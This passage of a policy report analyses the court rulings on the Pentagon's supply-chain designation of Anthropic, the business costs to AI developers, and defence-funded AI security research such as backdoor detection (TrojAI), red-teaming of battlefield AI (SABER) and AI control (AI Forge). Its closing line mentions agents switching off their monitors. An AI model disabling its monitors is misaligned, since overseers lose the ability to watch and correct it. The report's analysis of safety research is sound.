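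Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The company had to show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech. Its lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly.

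Lin rejected this largely because of what officials had written. Michael's memo gave four reasons why the risk had grown:

1. Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law.
2. It asked for an "approval role" in operational decisions.
3. It used the talks for public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
4. Its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

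The third reason was direct evidence that the company's public statements had counted against it. The fourth rested on a remark by one unnamed executive to a software vendor. The record did not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's performance. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Lin also relied on timing. Officials had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute became public, and they acted the day after Amodei's statement. This evidence is weaker than the memo because the statement contained both the company's criticism and its final refusal, and the date alone cannot show which provoked the government.

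Courts usually give the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin decided that this more lenient standard did not apply, because an ordinary customer cannot forbid other companies to deal with a supplier. She added that Anthropic would have won under that standard too. At a hearing in July, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

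Lin also thought the government had denied Anthropic due process by barring it before giving reasons or hearing its reply. This mattered in practice because the company could easily have explained that it had no way to switch Claude off. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the 3 March determination under the 2018 law until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

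Lin then turned to the 2010 law, which covers the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage, maliciously tamper with or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. She concluded that Congress was worried about hidden attacks, and that a company arguing openly over a contract is not an adversary. The Pentagon's own instructions from 2012 referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

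Hegseth had skipped steps that the law and the Pentagon's regulations required. He told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available but did not discuss any that he had considered, even though the department could have just stopped buying Claude. The regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

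The government argued that its normal purchasing powers, though less intrusive, would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. This is a fair concern, since Claude reached Maven through Palantir. But Michael had not mentioned it in his memo, and Lin noted that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

She concluded that the official reasons were probably a pretext. Michael had prepared the factual basis one business day after Hegseth announced the result. In a declaration on 17 March, he warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. In April, the White House was also discussing how to work with Anthropic in sensitive areas on its new model, Mythos. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found those discussions hard to reconcile with a belief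 that the company was a saboteur.

The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin set aside Hegseth's order and the designation, and blocked agencies from carrying out the president's ban. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's right to argue for limits on Claude's use without being punished for it. It did not require the Pentagon to accept those limits, and the Pentagon remained free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier.

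### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the government from the beginning. On 8 April they refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law while they considered the case. They contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing how the military obtained vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

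At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that Claude's unpredictability could itself justify the Pentagon's concern. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the Pentagon reviewed its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June, which led Anthropic to file a second petition. After Lin's August ruling, Anthropic told the appeals judges that her decision should carry weight, and the government urged them to reject that argument.

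On 25 September Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued presence in its systems created a risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Much of the case depended on whether the 2018 law required intent to harm. The law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that a supplier had to mean harm, because Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind.

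The majority disagreed, for reasons set out in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic and strongly criticises the ruling. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires bad motives or secrecy, so the judges considered Anthropic's actions and not its motives.

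These definitions cover much of a developer's ordinary work, including the training that controls a model's behaviour. If a developer trains a new version to decline a task that the Pentagon considers lawful, it denies a use of the product. On the majority's reading, this could count as manipulation even if the developer acted openly and for safety reasons. Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

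The wording of the law gives the majority some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to introducing an unwanted function but not to manipulating a product, which suggests that it distinguished between the two. However, the surrounding words describe sabotage, malice and taking data, and people often interpret the last item in a list in light of the others. The majority's definitions also seem to fit almost any software company, since all such companies control how their products work and nearly all software licences forbid something.

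This was Henderson's main objection. She applied the same rules of interpretation, along with the law's legislative history, and concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception to carry out "intentionally subversive acts." Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

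Her reading fits the purpose of the law better. A buyer can read a contract term before signing, so it does not need emergency powers to protect itself from one. The majority had a stronger argument about limits a supplier might train into later versions, because a buyer cannot read those in advance. Even so, the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides when to start using it.

### Why the two courts disagreed

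The laws themselves explain only part of the disagreement:

| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law on supply chains | Passed in 2010 | Passed in 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Did the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Other actions under review | President's ban; order to contractors | None |
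| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation and both orders blocked | Exclusion upheld |

The difference in wording could justify opposite conclusions on whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk, but it cannot explain why only one court found retaliation. The same First Amendment applies in both courts, and both designations came from the same dispute.

The courts were judging different actions, however. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott order with no legal basis, which looked much more like punishment than a purchasing decision. The D.C. Circuit reviewed Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. That is closer to a customer's normal choice, so a legitimate motive was easier to believe.

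The judges also disagreed about how far to trust officials. Katsas and Rao thought that assessments of national security called for "more deference". Lin agreed that the government was owed deference, but she found no evidence to defer to on the central question, whether Anthropic might sabotage its model. The appeals judges did not think the Pentagon needed such evidence, because they read the 2018 law to mean that a restriction imposed in good faith could be enough.

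The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from building it into Pentagon work, although Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business. On 13 October the company asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks they probably will, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on. The court had not publicly decided on the request when Morse wrote on 20 November. The government had also appealed against Lin's preliminary order of March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

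### A limit in the contract or in the model?

A supplier that does not want the Pentagon to use its model for some lawful purpose can write the limit into the contract, train it into the model, or do both. The rulings make each choice riskier than it looked in 2025.

A contractual limit is visible to the customer, who can negotiate over it or go elsewhere. Lin's reasoning would protect a supplier from being called a saboteur for asking for one. But companies excluded under the 2018 law must challenge their exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, where they cannot rely on her interpretation unless the full court changes the September ruling. Anthropic also took that legal risk for terms it had no technical means of enforcing.

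A refusal trained into the model works even on a classified network the supplier cannot access. But it is also closer to what worried Katsas, a model that stops unexpectedly during an operation. Keeping the refusal secret could cause the supplier legal trouble even under the narrower readings that Lin and Henderson preferred, since both were concerned with covert acts. A supplier that trains in a limit should therefore tell the Pentagon exactly what the model will decline and help testers verify it.

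Disclosure would make the limit part of the product's specification, which officials could accept or reject before relying on the model. Officials who accepted a limit would find it awkward to call it a threat to national security later. They might do so anyway, since the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two restrictions for about two years before objecting to them.

Whether a supplier is excluded depends heavily on the Pentagon's own choices. If motive is irrelevant, OpenAI has more power to "deny" a use than Anthropic ever had, because OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety software. The Pentagon still signed with OpenAI, and the September ruling does not require officials to treat suppliers with similar powers alike. Suppliers also cannot count on a court to step in quickly, since Anthropic's exclusion took effect immediately and the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it.

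Where a supplier puts a limit should depend on the reason for it. If the supplier thinks its model is too unreliable for a task, it can give the Pentagon its test results and state in the specification that the model is unsuitable. The military could still use the model for that task, but it would know the failure rate, and the supplier would have a record of its warning. This would have addressed much of Anthropic's concern about autonomous warfare, though the company would have given up the final decision. It would have done little about surveillance, because the company mainly feared that the model would be effective at it. To prevent that use, a supplier needs a contract term, a trained refusal or a willingness to lose the sale, unless Congress changes the law.

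## What did refusing and agreeing cost the AI companies?

Anthropic put very little of its revenue directly at risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms. The greater danger was that other customers would drop Claude to protect their own government work. Some did, but Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between February and May 2026, and investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion in November. Companies that accepted the terms gained access to classified networks but little guaranteed money.

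### The contract itself

The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. In February 2026 Anthropic announced "run-rate revenue" of $14 billion. This is a projection that companies typically make by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12, as Willison (2026) explains. At that rate the agreement could supply about 0.7 percent of the company's revenue. The share then shrank as Anthropic grew:

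| Date | Annualised revenue | Pentagon agreement at its maximum |
|---|---:|---:|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | 1.1% |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | 0.7% |
| 6 April 2026 | More than $30 billion | 0.3% |
| May 2026 | More than $47 billion | 0.2% |

Anthropic (2026) gave the May figure when it announced new investment, and Willison took the December and April figures from an earlier announcement. Between February and May, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by an average of more than $300 million a day. At that pace, about eight hours of growth replaced the most the company could have earned from the agreement in a year.

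Even $100 million a year is a high estimate of the agreement's value, given how little the Pentagon committed at the start, though Anthropic also had other defence income.

Anthropic also lost civilian customers because of President Trump's order of 27 February. According to the summary judgment order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and over the next few days the Treasury stopped using it and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders. State Department officials told staff to cancel everything with the company and "strip them out as a sub[contractor]".

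### Why the indirect threat was larger

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) warned that Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic could be disastrous, because Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also supplied the military.

Google and Amazon Web Services each owned at least a tenth of Anthropic's shares, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Anthropic also sells Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and trains it on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. If all four companies had obeyed Hegseth literally, Anthropic would have struggled to train new models or deliver them to anyone, including customers with no connection to defence.

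The formal designation was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that it applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract, and that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected.

Contractors still found the narrower rule hard to apply. For example, a company that had used Claude to write part of a program it later sold to the Army would have to work out whether it could keep that code. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology associations told the D.C. Circuit that contractors had lost contracts, frozen partnerships and faced re-engineering products, without clear guidance on what the rule covered. The associations were supporting Anthropic, so they had reason to stress the disruption, but many of their members sell to the Pentagon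 and had little to gain from annoying it.

According to the San Francisco court's record, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion about being associated with it, though these enquiries did not necessarily lead to lost sales. Defence contractors also began reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. The damage went beyond defence work. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

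Anthropic told the court that, if all the restrictions stood, it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It said its total 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic's request for emergency relief from the D.C. Circuit included evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A hypothetical loss of $3 billion would be 30 times the most that the Pentagon agreement could pay in a year. It would equal about a fifth of Anthropic's annualised revenue as of February, but only 6 percent of the May figure.

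These forecasts seem to conflict with Amodei's assurance to customers, but both could be true. A few customers may provide much of the revenue, and nervous customers may leave even if the law does not require it. Still, Anthropic had an interest in calming its customers and in alarming the judges, so neither statement is a good substitute for sales figures.

The judges also disagreed about the financial danger to Anthropic. Judge Lin wrote that the government's actions threatened to "cripple" the company, while the D.C. Circuit called the financial risk "relatively contained". Anthropic's later results seem closer to the D.C. Circuit's view. However, Lin had suspended the president's ban and Hegseth's order after only a month, so the effect of a long boycott by every military contractor is unknown.

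### How quickly the Pentagon left

On 15 June the Department of War announced that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). If the figure is right, the department had completed at least two thirds of the move in 57 percent of the 180 days it had allowed itself.

The figure is hard to interpret because the department did not define "workflow". A tool that tidies memos could count as much as one that helps analysts identify targets, and officials would probably move the easy tasks first. The Pentagon also wanted to show that it did not need Anthropic. In March, Emil Michael had described the company as "deeply embedded" in the department, and troops were still using Claude in the war with Iran.

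Still, the claim suggests that a supplier's position on classified networks is less secure than it looks. Anthropic was the only leading developer there, so it should have been hard to replace. If the Pentagon could move most of its work away from Anthropic within four months, during a war, other suppliers have less reason to think that being useful will protect them if they refuse a demand.

### What the companies that agreed gained

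The Pentagon was preparing alternatives before it excluded Anthropic. In mid-February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that officials were negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI about classified work and insisting on the "all lawful purposes" standard. An official said one of the three had accepted the standard and the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. Anthropic therefore could not expect its rivals to refuse the standard too.

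All three later reached agreements that gave them a chance to sell to users only Anthropic had been able to reach, and to learn what those users needed. But the Pentagon did not offer any of them the position Anthropic had held. According to Fortune, Michael said of the AI companies, "I want all of them," because he needed "redundancy".

The Pentagon can move work to whichever supplier is cheapest or most accommodating, which reduces what each company gains by accepting the terms. A company that gave up its restrictions to get in has no guarantee of a large share. The published sums do not suggest that OpenAI agreed for the immediate income, though its other military sales may be much larger than the $2 million on record under its 2025 agreement, and access could become valuable later.

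Avoiding punishment may have been worth more than the contract. After 27 February, every supplier could see that refusing might cost it business with other agencies and with military contractors. That risk gave companies a reason to agree even if they expected to earn very little from the Pentagon.

### Staff and consumers

Companies that agreed risked upsetting their own employees. In March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. In the San Francisco case, 38 people working at major AI companies argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers.

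Thirty-eight people are a tiny fraction of the industry's workforce, and they were objecting to how the government treated Anthropic. Some may not have objected to their own employers' military work. Google signed its classified agreement in April, the month after its employees filed their brief. Staff opinion seems to have had less influence than it did over Project Maven in 2018, perhaps because rivals were ready to take the work and the government had shown what it might do to a company that refused.

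Anthropic would have had staff problems of its own if it had agreed. A source told Axios that some Anthropic engineers were already uneasy about working with the Pentagon at all. The company also told the court that giving up its limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it. Anthropic had an interest in saying this in court, but a company that recruits people by promising safety would plausibly lose some of them if it dropped a public commitment.

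Amodei tried to use OpenAI's agreement to damage his rival's reputation. In an internal memo of 27 February that The Information later published, he dismissed the safety measures OpenAI had announced as "safety theater". He was not neutral, but outsiders also criticised the terms shortly before OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause. The criticism may therefore have led OpenAI to give the Pentagon less freedom under the contract than it had been prepared to, apparently at little financial cost.

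If enough consumers left, they could hurt a company more than its staff could. Suppose a chatbot company earns $100 million a year from the Pentagon and charges the public $20 a month. It would lose $100 million in subscription revenue if about 417,000 subscribers cancelled and stayed away for a year. About 8,300 cancellations would match the $2 million recorded for OpenAI.

A jump in cancellations or app downloads during the week of a controversy is weak evidence of the cost to a company unless it lasts. Many people who delete a chatbot app never paid for it, and some of those who did pay will come back. Opinion polls are also weak evidence, because people can disapprove of a company's military work and keep using its product.

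### What investors made of it

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, two and a half times its valuation in February. The money included $5 billion from Amazon, one of the military suppliers that Hegseth had ordered to stop dealing with the company. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November at $83 each, which was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

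Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, the most ever raised in one. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that the shares opened 34 percent above the offer price the next day, but that the gain had shrunk to about 14 percent by the afternoon.

Investors evidently did not think the dispute would ruin Anthropic, but it may have lowered the price they were willing to pay. They valued the company at about 27 times its annualised revenue in February and about 21 times in May. Political risk could explain part of that fall, but investors also tend to pay a lower multiple as a company gets bigger, because it becomes harder to keep growing at the same rate. We cannot tell from the valuations alone how much each factor contributed.

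The investors who supported Anthropic in court included the Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility. Several of these groups choose investments partly on ethical grounds, so their support is weak evidence of what ordinary shareholders wanted.

Anthropic warned in its share prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October, that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the president's order and the designation (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*). It also warned that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company added that its position on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory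 action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) pointed out that companies routinely warn investors about changes in government policy. They can be sued for omitting a serious risk, so they have good reason to list anything that might go wrong. Because the passage uses the word "may", it also does not establish how much revenue Anthropic had already lost.

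Another risk in the prospectus had already occurred. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. Roytburg cites media reports that the order came after Amazon researchers found a security weakness, so it apparently had a different cause from the Pentagon dispute. But both events raised much the same worry for investors, that the government could suddenly cut off a large part of the company's business.

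Public shareholders may eventually press Anthropic to avoid such fights. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that analysts could see the company as slow and "too safe" if a competitor released a better model first. Shareholders would find it hard to force a change, because Anthropic is better protected from them than most defence suppliers are. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The law also requires the company to balance profit against its stated public purpose.

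### A company that lives on defence sales

Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the Pentagon excluded it, but it was already growing fast, so the growth does not show that refusing was good for business. The company says its revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. Annualised revenue from its programming tool, Claude Code, more than doubled in the first six weeks of 2026, before Trump's order.

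Anthropic's total revenue grew by roughly a third each month from the end of December to 12 February, and by roughly half each month from then until 6 April. Some customers may have come because they admired the refusal, and others because they wanted the new model Anthropic had released in early February. Revenue might also have grown faster without the dispute.

A smaller company that depends on defence would have been in a much weaker position. Anthropic feared losing between 50 and 100 percent of its defence-related revenue. The same proportional loss would cut total revenue by 45 to 90 percent at a company that makes 90 percent of its sales to defence customers, but by at most 5 percent at one that makes 5 percent of its sales to them.

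A smaller company might also run out of money before it won in court. Lin gave her final ruling six months after the exclusion. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, but a start-up with enough cash for four months could have closed before the ruling.

A defence specialist would probably lose less by agreeing. It has no consumers to offend, and people who object to military work are unlikely to apply for its jobs. EdgeRunner AI, for instance, already wants military models to stop refusing, so it would give up very little by accepting an "any lawful use" term. Such companies can still argue with the Pentagon about testing or reliability, since a failure in the field could lose them their main customer, but they are much less likely to insist on limits the Pentagon does not want.

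Large commercial developers can better afford to lose a Pentagon contract, but they are also more exposed to pressure through other companies, because their cloud hosts, chip suppliers, investors and biggest customers often sell to the military too. Ending Anthropic's contract would have cost it less than 1 percent of its revenue, which was a weak threat compared with Hegseth's order to contractors.

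## Does defence money change what safety researchers work on?

Economists have good evidence that military money affects how much research companies do, but they know much less about how it affects the questions researchers choose. In AI safety, defence agencies mostly fund security, reliability and better testing. Nobody seems to have measured whether this funding draws researchers away from other safety work or adds to it.

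### How military money moves company research

Governments may favour industries that are already growing, so simply comparing industries that get more and less military money would be misleading. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The intellectual spoils of war*, dealt with this by using predicted changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's commercial prospects. They studied industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual companies in France. When government-funded research rose by 10 percent, companies increased their own research spending by 5 to 6 percent on average. The estimate in an earlier version was 4.3 percent.

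In a hypothetical industry where the government spends $1 billion on research and companies spend $4 billion, an extra $100 million of public money would lead companies to spend another $200 million to $240 million. Moretti and colleagues also found that private research rose in the same industry in other countries.

These results are evidence against the fear that public money just replaces private money, but they measure the amount of research, not its subject. AI safety might also respond differently from a whole industry. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so a new project may need to take staff from existing ones until more people are trained.

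Companies add their own money partly because a US research contract often carries an unwritten promise that a company that succeeds may get a much larger production contract without competition. Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, give the example of Blue Origin, which offered to cover up to $2 billion of NASA's costs to stay in the running for a Moon lander. Belenzon and Cioaca matched federal contracts to thousands of publicly traded American companies. To separate cause from coincidence, they used changes in government spending that were unrelated to any one company's technology, such as those caused by budget windfalls and the end of the Cold War.

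An extra $10 million in research contracts led a company to spend $4.7 million more of its own money on research. Its scientists published 3 percent more papers and it employed 10 percent more renowned scientists, but it did not file more patents. The published version, *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (2025), found the effect mainly in large companies that both do the research and make the product. The effect has weakened because the government increasingly awards production contracts separately from research contracts.

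Belenzon and Cioaca had to infer the unwritten promise from these patterns, and the data in the 2023 version of their paper end in 2015, before Anthropic and xAI existed. But the leading AI developers do their own research and sell the results, and other transaction agreements carry a similar promise. The July 2025 agreements may therefore have led developers to spend more on military research than the Pentagon's initial $2 million each would suggest. How much of that went to safety would depend on what they thought a production contract would reward.

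### Open and narrow competitions

The way an agency asks for research can matter as much as how much it pays. From 2018 the US Air Force ran two kinds of competition for small companies side by side. In conventional competitions the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft, while in open ones companies could propose any technology they thought it might need.

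*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared companies that narrowly won an award with companies that narrowly lost. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, so a company near the cutoff could hardly have ensured that it won. The main comparison covered 2,283 companies that had not won such an award before.

Winning an open award raised a company's chance of later getting an ordinary military contract by 11.4 percentage points (the sample average was about 17 percent), its chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points (the average was about 7 percent), and its chance of getting a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but they made a company more likely to win another award from the same small-business programme, which the study treats as a sign of dependence.

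Differences between the companies the two competitions attracted do not fully explain the result. Open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to conventional competitions, and conventional awards led to more patenting when their topics were less specific.

The study is a limited guide to AI safety because it covers small companies, excludes secret projects, and measures no safety outcomes. One author worked for the Air Force and another held an unpaid government position, but the study's method is strong and a leading economics journal published the results.

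An open competition could help a start-up whose new method for detecting model failures no official had thought to request. But it could equally help a company that only wants to make weapons faster. Anduril's first government contract was an open Air Force award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 the company had won at least $756 million in military contracts. Companies in open competitions tend to propose things they can sell to civilians, so officials may still need to specifically request work on safety problems that have no civilian market.

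### What the agencies fund

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays outside teams to attempt risky research for the Pentagon, runs the largest group of public programmes. One former director estimated that 85 to 90 percent of its projects fail, according to The New Republic. A disappointing result from a DARPA safety programme is therefore not unusual and does not mean that the agency was insincere.

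DARPA's work on AI security began before the current wave of language models. Small changes to an image can make a model misidentify what the image shows. When DARPA announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), it described the field as "increasingly pessimistic" about defences against such attacks, MeriTalk reported. DOT&E's *GARD* (2022) lists the programme's aims as building a theory of where machine learning is vulnerable and finding the properties that would make it more robust.

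GARD produced software that others could use. Miller (2022) reported on the public release of its tools in *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, and Harper (2024) reported in *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* that DARPA had passed its technology on for military use. But GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, did not guarantee robustness. In describing a later programme, SABER, DARPA wrote that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

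Researchers have shown that attackers can poison training data, fool cameras with printed patches and steal models, but DARPA says they have usually done so in conditions much simpler than a battlefield. DARPA's SABER programme is building a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, to test whether such attacks work in battlefield conditions. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says there is no well-developed way to check AI systems already in the field for these vulnerabilities, yet DARPA's parent department is trying to put new models into use within 30 days.

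IARPA, the research funder for the US intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI programme to look for backdoors, which make a model behave normally until it meets a hidden trigger. A reliable detector would have been useful in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because officials feared that a developer could hide unwanted behaviour in a new version of a model. The British government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million. It brings together intelligence agencies, defence agencies and universities to study how AI affects national security.

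Other programmes address whether a system can be trusted to do its job. AI Quantified seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, and when and why it will fail. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit rules that engineers can check. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) lists ANSR's budget as $9.6 million in 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026. It attributes the fall in 2026 to a reorganisation and to the programme probably being nearly finished, so the fall is not good evidence that DARPA lost interest.

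| Programme | Funder | Aim | Main kind of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | DARPA | Defend models against deceptive inputs | Security |
| SABER | DARPA | Attack battlefield AI to find its weaknesses | Security |
| TrojAI | IARPA | Detect hidden triggers in models | Security |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research | British government | Study AI's effects on national security | Security |
| AI Quantified | DARPA | Guarantee what a system can do | Reliability |
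| ANSR | DARPA | Combine learning with explicit rules | Reliability |
| In the Moment | DARPA | Match an algorithm's choices to those of trusted people | Alignment with chosen experts |
| ASIMOV | DARPA | Measure whether autonomous weapons can follow ethical norms | Assurance |
| AI Forge | DARPA and the National Science Foundation | Make models understandable, controllable and hard to attack | Controllability and security |

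The Pentagon's known budgets for inventing better tests are small. The 2025 request for ASIMOV was $22 million, and DARPA puts the president's 2027 request for the whole agency at $5.039 billion, more than 200 times as much. The Pentagon is also cutting the staff who oversee its existing tests.

### Ethics as a military research question

ASIMOV and In the Moment come closest to what AI researchers call alignment. In the Moment concerns decisions experts disagree on, such as which casualty a medic should treat first, and measures how closely an algorithm's choices match those of particular people. ASIMOV tries to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and whether an autonomous weapon is ready for it. Its teams generate scenarios and make them gradually harder. A hypothetical series starts with a lone enemy vehicle, adds a bystander, and then makes it unclear whether the vehicle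 is an ambulance.

DARPA says ASIMOV does not build weapons or design the algorithms that control them. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the work "wildly aspirational" and said nobody knew whether it was possible (DARPA, 2024).

Seven organisations won contracts, including the arms makers Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab. *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2024) reports an $8 million award to CoVar, a small technology company. Kitware (2024), a software company that advertises its work on ethical AI, announced an award of $3.9 million. Evidently, both companies that specialise in trustworthy AI and companies that sell weapons can make money from defence research.

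A philosopher whose team lost the bid told The New Republic that Raytheon, now called RTX, working out the ethics of AI weapons sounded like a satirical headline. A losing bidder has a reason to complain, but the conflict of interest is real, because a weapons maker could favour a benchmark on which its own products would do well. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns on robotic weapons, replied that arms companies set the ethical terms for their own weapons anyway. If so, a published benchmark would be an improvement, because outsiders could at least criticise it. DARPA has promised to make the work public and to let anyone use the tools.

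Asaro's more serious doubt is about measurement. He argues that people develop moral judgement partly by making mistakes and living with them, and that a machine cannot do this by practising a scenario billions of times. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, thinks the research would be useful even if it proved only that nobody can capture ethics in a computer. She has the better case for spending the money, provided the Pentagon would accept a negative answer.

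Under the programme's definition of ethics, Kitware's benchmark combines military ethics, the laws of war and the commander's intent. These normally agree, but if a commander orders an unlawful strike, a weapon cannot comply with all three. A benchmark could record that conflict without settling whether the weapon should carry out the order.

### What gets little money

Most of the programmes serve a customer who wants a system to obey its operator and resist its enemies. Kimberly Sablon, an official in the Pentagon's research office, listed similar priorities in a June 2025 talk: AI that works in unfamiliar conditions, resists tampering and earns the trust of the troops who use it (Sablon, 2025).

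None of the programmes appears to pay for training models to decline lawful requests, or for research on preventing AI-assisted surveillance of the sponsor's own citizens. A defence agency has no obvious reason to fund either. Researchers who think these problems are important will need money from developers, charities or civilian agencies.

AI Forge, which DARPA and the US National Science Foundation announced in June 2026, goes further than the older programmes. It will fund university teams to work on 15 challenges in three areas: interpretability (understanding why a model behaves as it does), AI control and resistance to attack. The control research is meant to produce evidence that today's models stay within limits, and to prepare for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems", according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). Many researchers worried about advanced AI want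 the same thing, and an army has its own reasons to want it, especially after incidents in which agents switched off their monitors.

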